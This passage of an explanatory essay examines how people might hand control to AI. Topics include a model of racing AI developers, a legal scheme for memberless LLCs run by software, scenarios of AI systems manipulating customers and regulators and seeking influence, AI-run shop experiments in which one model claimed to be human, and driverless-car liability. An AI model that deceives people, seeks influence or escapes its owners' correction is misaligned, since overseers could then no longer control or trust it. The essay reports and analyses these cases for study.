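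In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
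|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does making skill matter more. Adding teams usually raises it. When skill hardly matters (μ close to 0), the teams take no precautions. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own skill or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close will cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

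In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between competitors, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 1 takes every precaution, while one with a lead of 0.1 and a bitter rival accepts a 90% chance of disaster. These results quantify a disagreement from 2011, when Jaan Tallinn worried about owners competing on equal terms and Holden Karnofsky expected one to be far ahead. In the model, each is right about the situation he had in mind.

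These percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one prize, which goes to a single team. The teams' capabilities are independent of one another, and all teams feel the same enmity towards each other. Each team knows exactly how much danger it accepts in exchange for speed, which no real developer does. There is also no government, and the teams can't make binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommended agreements, joint projects and mergers as remedies. Competition between ordinary firms is gentler in one way, because a firm that comes second this year can still trade next year and can learn from any accident the winner has.

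In the two-firm table, firms accept mistakes that cost them some money. The race model adds a case in which teams cut their precautions even though they know a disaster would leave them with nothing.

### A company with no members

A company run by an AI would normally have owners who could take back control. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to remove the owners in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2015. His method uses the American limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. A private operating agreement governs how an LLC makes decisions, and it can already require the company to pay its owners whatever a piece of software calculates. Bayern proposed letting software determine everything else as well.

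He restated the method in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019):

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The law still doesn't recognise the software as a person, but the LLC that the software runs can legally own a building, sign a lease or sue a customer, and nobody inside the company can overrule it. Bayern thought the software could be as simple as a broker of online computing power, as long as it could hire a lawyer if somebody sued the company.

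The argument depends on step 4. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern 2019) explains that this rule is only a default, which an operating agreement may change or eliminate. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

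The lawyer Matthew Scherer made the main reply, in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer concluded that a company with no members stops being an LLC. He also doubted that legislators had meant to let software own things, and he expected courts to stop it. Bayern answered that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section of the same law plainly allows for a period without members. Bayern's reading of the wording seems stronger. But judges sometimes reject a literal reading that leads to a result they find absurd, so the wording alone may not determine how they would treat such a company.

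Bayern also proposed ways around an unfavourable ruling. A founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder can recruit 1,000 strangers as members and write an agreement that requires 990 of them to consent to any change. Eleven refusals would block a change, and Bayern suggested paying 20 members in advance to vote no. One cooperative state would be enough, because American courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

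In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading and was alarmed by it. He argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that a company can move to another jurisdiction if its own becomes strict. Governments would struggle to detect such control, since most American states let people form companies without revealing who controls them. He also thought it virtually impossible for any one state to regulate control by software, because states compete to register companies.

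LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because a program cannot be arrested or deterred by prison. His example was a broker that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. Human criminals already exploit the weakness he identified in company registration. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

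It is also unclear why many founders would take step 4. Someone who wants profits from an AI-run company has good reason to stay a member and keep the power to intervene. The agreement could pay founders after they leave, but they would then depend on a program that nobody can correct. Competition is a much better explanation for companies that AIs run for human owners than for companies without owners. The legal device matters more for founders with other motives, such as a wish to hide from the police or a belief that an AI deserves independence.

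Legislators have since responded, but mostly to the question of whether an AI can itself be a legal person. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These bans may not cover Bayern's scheme, in which the legal person is the company rather than the software. A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature comes closer to covering it, because it would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company, or in a "similar role". A court might decide that this includes software whose output binds an LLC, but the founder could form the LLC in another state.

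Some lawyers would rather regulate AI managers than ban them. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that American corporations must have human managers while other kinds of firm need not, and recommends allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations. Arbel (2026) proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. A court could threaten the AI with damages because it would control the company's money and computers and so have something to lose, and its actions could always be traced to a human owner. Humans would still own the company, unlike under Bayern's device, but whether they kept control would depend on how closely they watched the AI.

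### From one firm to a whole society

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, describes what widespread delegation to AI might lead to. Training makes AI systems good at whatever people can measure, which is often only a stand-in for what they want. A police department that wants less crime may measure reported crime, and an AI can lower that number by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. Companies would use AI to raise profits, at first mostly by serving customers better and later increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. The figures would keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to tell that anything was wrong, or to do much about it.

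Sotala had worried that an AI with a lot of responsibility "might not remain docile forever". In this part of Christiano's scenario, the AI systems do harm without rebelling, by succeeding at the goals their owners gave them. The second part of the essay is closer to the older stories. Some systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them get it. A war or another shock could then make many automated systems fail together, at a time when people no longer know how to manage without them.

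The economist Robin Hanson objected that people have always hired agents who know more than they do, such as doctors and fund managers. He saw nothing in decades of economic research on these arrangements to suggest that losses become catastrophic as the agents get cleverer. This is a good reason to doubt that delegation must end badly. But a patient can get a second opinion from another human doctor, and a court can punish a dishonest fund manager. If AIs also gave the second opinions and prepared the court cases, experience with human agents would be a less reliable guide.

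In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) added that economies and governments have served people reasonably well so far partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. In the United States, wages have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A business that wants workers and customers has to offer people something. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' wages has to keep them working and fairly content, but one funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what they think.

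Kulveit and colleagues described several pressures on firms to replace people with AI. Firms that kept strict human oversight would fall behind those that gave AI more control. A firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, whereas a new engineer takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but hardly any such requirements apply to AI. Finally, a student who expects AI to do accounting in ten years may not study accounting, which leaves employers with fewer accountants and another reason to use AI.

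People might not feel poorer while this happened. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000, and the share that goes to consumers falls from 70% to 20%. Consumers can buy nearly three times as much (200 instead of 70), but most of the economy now produces things that aren't for them, such as computing centres that serve other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues called this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

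They also argued that the usual remedies would weaken each other. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, but rich AI companies could influence the state, and AI could shape public opinion. They concluded that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough, and that nobody had a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

One problem with this argument is that people, not machines, own companies. If AI systems obey their owners, the likely result is a small group of extremely powerful people, which is a different danger from humanity losing control. Kulveit and colleagues knew of this concern but thought power might pass to the AI systems themselves, because the systems' work would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, a claim for which they cited Christiano. The argument therefore still depends on his claim that owners would stop understanding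 their own systems. Admittedly, the difference between the two dangers may not matter much to people who aren't owners.

Another reason for doubt is that the process is gradual by definition, so voters would have years to tax AI or reserve certain decisions for people while they still had influence. They could even ask obedient AIs how best to do it. This seems a good reason to think the outcome is avoidable, but voters would have to act before the harm was obvious, and a country that acted alone might lose business to others.

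Wages' share of income stayed stable through a century of automation, which suggests that people find new work when machines take the old. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. If that happens, the past century would be a poor guide. They don't estimate how quickly firms would hand over decisions, though one can begin to check this.

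### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, tried the idea in an experiment called *Project Vend*. A version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI, which they called Claudius, lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

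In its second report on *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes how Claudius did better after it was given newer models, better software for tracking stock, and a rule that it must research prices and delivery times before making an offer. By December, loss-making weeks had become rare. Anthropic had also given Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic thought the profits might have come despite Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, which is a bad sign for using one AI to keep another in check.

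People kept more control than the term "AI-run" suggests. Claudius could not pay for anything without going through a human. Staff also had to intervene, for example when it was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract American law has banned since 1958. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

Andon Labs then opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Fortune (2026) reported that a founder spoke of having no human "decision-makers", though Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

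In August 2026 news outlets reported that Luna had fired someone. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. But Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna had done most of a manager's work on the case, and Andon Labs had kept the power to reject its recommendation. Few human managers would have decided differently with a record like that employee's, so we can't infer from this case how freely Andon Labs would use that power.

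Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the shop was losing money in September. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) adds that the manager tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling by buying 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

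These experiments show that a company will let an AI hire people and spend money when the sums are small. They are poor evidence of competitive pressure, because Andon Labs and Anthropic ran them to learn what would happen, and no rival shop forced them to. Competitors have no reason to copy the management of a shop that loses money. That could change quite quickly if the AI managers improve as Claudius did, but so far the first row of the payoff table looks better.

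People seem more willing to give up small personal decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods on behalf of the company's staff. Once trading began, the agents closed deals without asking anyone for approval, and in one of the four rounds the staff actually exchanged the goods. The stakes were low, since a bad deal would only leave someone with an unwanted household item.

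### Writing code and making decisions

Firms have gone further in software development, where many engineers now have agents write and change programs for them. But an engineer who asks Claude for a new billing page hands over only the task. The engineer has already decided that the company needs the page, and can reject the result or remove it later. In Sotala's scenario, the AI would decide whether to build the page.

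The distinction gets weaker when engineers stop reading everything an agent writes. Writing code involves many small choices, such as how long to keep a customer's data or what to do when a payment fails. Engineers who don't read the code leave these choices to the AI, even though nobody at the company decided to delegate them.

Research involves more judgement than most coding. An AI that chooses which experiment to run next is closer to making decisions than one that writes a program someone asked for.

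A researcher has to check the results when the success rate is 46%, because more than half of the attempts fail. If the rate reached 99%, a manager in a hurry would see checking as a waste of time, and a competitor that skipped it would move faster. Sotala's argument is about that later situation. OpenAI wants to reach it soon, and announced in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

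## Driverless cars, liability and the wish to stay in control

In the 2010s, the main objection to forecasts that people would hand control to AI systems was that law, institutions and people's own preferences would hold this back even where it was profitable. Driverless cars are a good test of that objection because they met all three kinds of resistance for more than ten years. While a laboratory that stops checking its AI's research mostly risks its own money, a company that removes the driver from a car may kill a stranger, and will then face the victim's family, the police, the licensing authority and nervous customers.

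### Why people expected restraint

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor described the liability problem in a 2012 article, *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. When a person drives, their insurer pays for most crashes, but when the car drives itself, victims will sue the manufacturer. A manufacturer could therefore make the roads safer and still face much higher liability costs. Even Sotala, who expected firms to delegate to AI systems, agreed that the risk of a malfunction would limit how much large, established companies did so.

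Regulators and professions also want a person to be responsible for what happens. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. In December 2015 California proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver ready to take over. In his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, published that year, the MIT historian of technology David Mindell argued that the pattern was broader. In deep-sea exploration, aviation and spaceflight, he wrote, people ended up supervising machines that had looked fully autonomous in the laboratory once lives and money depended on them.

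In 2011 Holden Karnofsky relied on people's wish to stay in control when he doubted that any reasonable person would be tempted to let Google Maps drive the car. Survey results supported his view. In 2015 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan surveyed about 500 American drivers. About 44% preferred a car with no self-driving at all, about 16% preferred one that drove itself completely, and 96% wanted to keep the steering wheel and pedals.

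The objection is strongest when these obstacles are combined. A company has to get past courts, regulators and customers, and any one of them might stop it.

### The forecasts and the delay

Companies expected to get past all of them quickly. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In December 2015 Elon Musk of Tesla predicted complete autonomy in about two years. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, and in September Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

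None of this happened by the predicted dates. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and in 2022 Ford closed the company that was developing its system. Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

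Companies mostly kept people in the driver's seat because the software was not good enough. Arizona's experience suggests that courts and regulators were not the main cause of this delay. Its governor, Doug Ducey, told state agencies to support self-driving tests in 2015, and in March 2018 he explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside. If law had been the main obstacle, empty cars should have become common in Phoenix that spring, but they did not. Fear of liability may have contributed, since a company that pays for its crashes has a good reason to wait until it has fewer of them, but this is hard to separate from ordinary engineering caution.

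### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was one of the companies testing driverless cars in Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision there. Just before ten at night, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe at 45 miles an hour. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

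The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2018) reported preliminary findings that the system classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It registered the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to. The company also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

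The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It voted three to nothing to name the operator's distraction as the probable cause. But it called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not properly recognised this risk or supervised its operators well. In the autumn before the crash, the company had cut its operators from two in each car to one. The other contributing factors the board listed included Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

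Prosecutors said in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. Uber gave up its self-driving division at the end of 2020.

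### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that human operators can do the same for an automated system. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had limited control over what it did. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. Elish posted a first version of the paper in April 2016, nearly two years before the Tempe crash.

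One of her main cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automatic systems. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

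American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not on this aircraft. Elish observed that American aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight, although software now does most of the flying. In her words, "control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." She accepted that automation had made flying much safer and did not oppose it.

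She also described a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed in an unusual sequence of commands, but the screen wrongly indicated that no dose had been delivered. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concluded that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is dramatic and public opinion forms before anyone has examined the machine. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver.

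Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. She had enough control to prevent the crash, if the safety board is right, and she was looking away from the road. But Uber chose to disable the automatic brakes and leave one person alone with a monotonous task, and nobody at Uber faced a criminal charge for those decisions.

This weakens the argument that institutions will preserve human control by demanding a responsible person. A company can satisfy that demand by paying someone to sit in the seat. It may even have a reason to keep an operator who rarely prevents a crash, because prosecutors are less likely to blame the company when an operator is present.

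### Permits granted and withdrawn

Uber had already used its operators in this way in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the $150 testing permit that California required. It argued that the cars were not really autonomous because a person was watching the road the whole time. California cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars within a week, and Uber sent them by lorry to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed them. He suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but other companies went on testing in the state.

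The safety board wanted the federal government to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests on public roads, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The federal road safety agency did not require such plans, but since June 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

A second company, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, lost its permission in California. In August 2023 state regulators had voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

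California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Officials said that Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

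Regulators twice stopped a company from operating driverless cars, but they never halted the industry as a whole. Waymo kept its permits and continued driving in San Francisco throughout.

### Robotaxis in 2026

By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its fleet had about 4,000 cars in October. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

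The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that the federal government began to require in 2021. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, but people often don't call the police about a scratch, so the researchers read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. Driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

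Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone could easily move a count of 64 up or down by 16, so the true reduction might be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) shows that the reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco.

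Waymo's own figures cover more driving. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calls this an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. The comparison may slightly overstate the reduction, because nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, so nobody inside the car could be hurt.

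Neither set of figures shows whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only about three in 271 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. Still, there is now quite strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where the cars operate.

### What passengers gave up

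These rides are weaker evidence about the wish for control than they seem, because taxi passengers already let a stranger drive, and a robotaxi only replaces the stranger with software. Car owners are a harder test because they normally drive themselves. Tesla sells them a system that steers, brakes and follows a route while they watch the road, and in October 2025 the company said that about 12% of its cars had a paid version. The price puts some owners off, as does the loss of control.

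Waymo also didn't need most people to change their minds. In 2016 the motoring organisation AAA found that three-quarters of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and in 2025 about 60% still were. A fleet of 4,000 cars can find enough riders among the rest. Pedestrians and other drivers have to share the road with the cars even if they object to them.

A little control may also satisfy people. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who saw a forecasting program make mistakes often went back to their own forecasts, even when these were worse. In later experiments, the researchers let people adjust the program's forecasts slightly. Far more people then chose to use it, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. If that holds outside the laboratory, companies can overcome much of the resistance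 by giving customers a control that hardly changes the result.

People still help run Waymo's service. When a car encounters something confusing, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to a remote worker, who may suggest a route. Waymo says the software remains in charge and may reject the suggestion. This reverses the roles in Karnofsky's tool AI, where the software advises and a person decides.

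### When liability favours the machine

The insurance institute's figures make it possible to test Marchant and Lindor's worry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every crash costs $20,000 and that whoever controls the car pays for it:

| Who drives | Crashes per million miles | Bill for a taxi company | Bill for a company that sells cars to private owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.06 | $81,200 | Almost nothing, because the owner's insurer pays |
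| Software | 1.28 | $25,600 | $25,600 |

The taxi company pays for crashes either way, so better software cuts its crash bill by more than two-thirds and also saves the driver's wages. For the company that sells cars, the same software raises that bill from almost nothing to $25,600. Liability therefore encourages companies to run driverless taxis and discourages them from selling driverless cars, which may help explain why fully driverless cars arrived as taxis rather than private cars.

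Manufacturers can accept liability if they think crashes will be rare enough. Volvo's chief executive promised in October 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an approved self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is on. This removes the moral crumple zone by law, but the company can then run the car without anyone supervising it.

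American juries can also hold the manufacturer partly responsible. In August 2025 a Miami jury decided a case about a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had bent down to look for his phone. The jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

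The law professor Ryan Abbott extended the argument in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Courts decide whether a driver was careless by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott argued that once computers clearly do better than people, courts should eventually judge people against the computer. A company that kept a human driver would then have to defend that choice. A hospital could have to do the same if it let a doctor overrule a more accurate program and the patient died.

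Insurers are much more cautious. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that they say they need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of automated cars' accidents before they can price automated miles differently from human ones. Liability favours the machine only after somebody has shown that it makes fewer mistakes. People can collect that evidence for cars because crashes are common and easy to count. When an AI runs a company or advises a general, the results may take years to appear, so there may never be comparable evidence.

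### Companies with little to lose

Comma.ai, a small company founded by the programmer George Hotz, is the car industry's clearest example of the risk-taking start-up that Sotala expected. In October 2016 it was about to sell a $999 device that let ordinary cars steer and brake themselves on motorways. The federal road safety agency sent a letter asking how the company knew that the device was safe. Hotz cancelled the product the next day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. A month later he published the software for anyone to download and install.

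Waymo, the overall winner, does not fit Sotala's prediction. It succeeded more through patience than through taking risks. Its owner, Alphabet, is one of the richest companies in the world and could afford to lose money for more than a decade while Waymo developed the technology. Small companies could take the legal risk but could not afford the engineering. Uber and General Motors had the money but lost their permission to test or operate after serious accidents.

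This might not carry over to software agents. A start-up can rent a powerful model by the hour and give it control of a business the same day, without years of development or a permit.

### Oversight by law and the pace of adoption

Outside transport, the most ambitious attempt to require human control is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The requirement covers systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These supervisors must also remain aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it.

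Employers and banks were due to start following these rules in August 2026. In July, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly to reduce burdens on European business. The second reason is competitive pressure on a regulator, and it resembles the way Arizona welcomed the driverless cars that California had turned away.

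The Act also leaves out some of the cases that worried writers in the 2010s. It exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading software. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules.

European courts have been stricter about nominal supervision. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and companies had hoped to avoid the restriction by having a person issue the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could count as an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. The judges considered what the person actually contributed, which is necessary to prevent rubber-stamping.

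Some researchers think that institutions will slow AI down even without such rules. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety concerns. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) kept the main point while expecting AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials.

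Figures on business use fit this view fairly well. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited a Census Bureau survey showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI, with the share above 60% in computing and publishing. But these figures don't measure how much businesses delegate to AI. A bakery that uses a chatbot to reword its menu and a software company that lets agents change its code all night both count as users. The share of businesses using AI could rise slowly while those that already use it give it much more to do.

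Kapoor and colleagues also don't want institutions to keep every barrier to delegation. They describe bottlenecks as the starting point of analysis and ask whether drug testing could become faster. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. This is a reasonable position on cars, but it means that some of the people who best understand what slows delegation would remove those barriers once a machine has a good enough record.

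The evidence from cars suggests that law and institutions have mostly shaped how people delegate driving to AI. They slowed delegation somewhat and stopped individual companies, but they did not stop delegation itself. The wish to stay in control was an even weaker obstacle, because delegation could go ahead with only a minority of people willing to ride.

Officials' power to stop a company may also shrink as more people rely on driverless cars. When California suspended Cruise, passengers could still book a Waymo or a taxi with a human driver, so the suspension caused little disruption. If driverless cars provided nearly all the rides and most taxi drivers had found other work, officials would have to weigh a dangerous software fault against leaving a city without taxis.

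## Releasing an AI on principle, out of confidence or in desperation

Regulators could stop Cruise because it needed permits and paying passengers. Someone who frees an AI out of conviction or fear may need neither. Sotala's list of motives for release included conviction, confidence and desperation, along with crime and terrorism. Fines and insurance costs can make a firm reconsider, but they do little to deter a person who thinks releasing the AI is right or who expects to die within months.

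### Machines as successors

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried for years to build artificial brains, expected some people to want machines to replace humanity. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that the main political issue of the twenty-first century might be which species should dominate the planet.

He set out the dispute in a later paper, *The Artilect War*. An "artilect", or artificial intellect, would be a machine with godlike intelligence. De Garis estimated that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, and that a handheld computer storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. These figures measure only raw speed, and he accepted that engineers would still have to learn from neuroscience how to make such a machine intelligent.

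De Garis used the name "Cosmists" for people who want to build artilects. They consider human concerns petty compared with a universe billions of years old, and they see humanity as "the stepping stone to the creation of a higher form of being". Their opponents, the Terrans, fear that artilects would exterminate people as pests. De Garis expected the Terrans to try to kill the Cosmists before the machines became too strong, and he expected the resulting war to kill billions. He got that figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is a poor forecasting method.

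His friend Ben Goertzel, also an AI researcher, gave the Cosmist view a gentler form. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) asked why we should regret our disappearance if our successors are more intelligent and creative than we are, and perhaps more ethical and loving. One answer is that nobody could confirm beforehand that our successors would have these qualities. Another is that most of the people who disappeared would have preferred to live.

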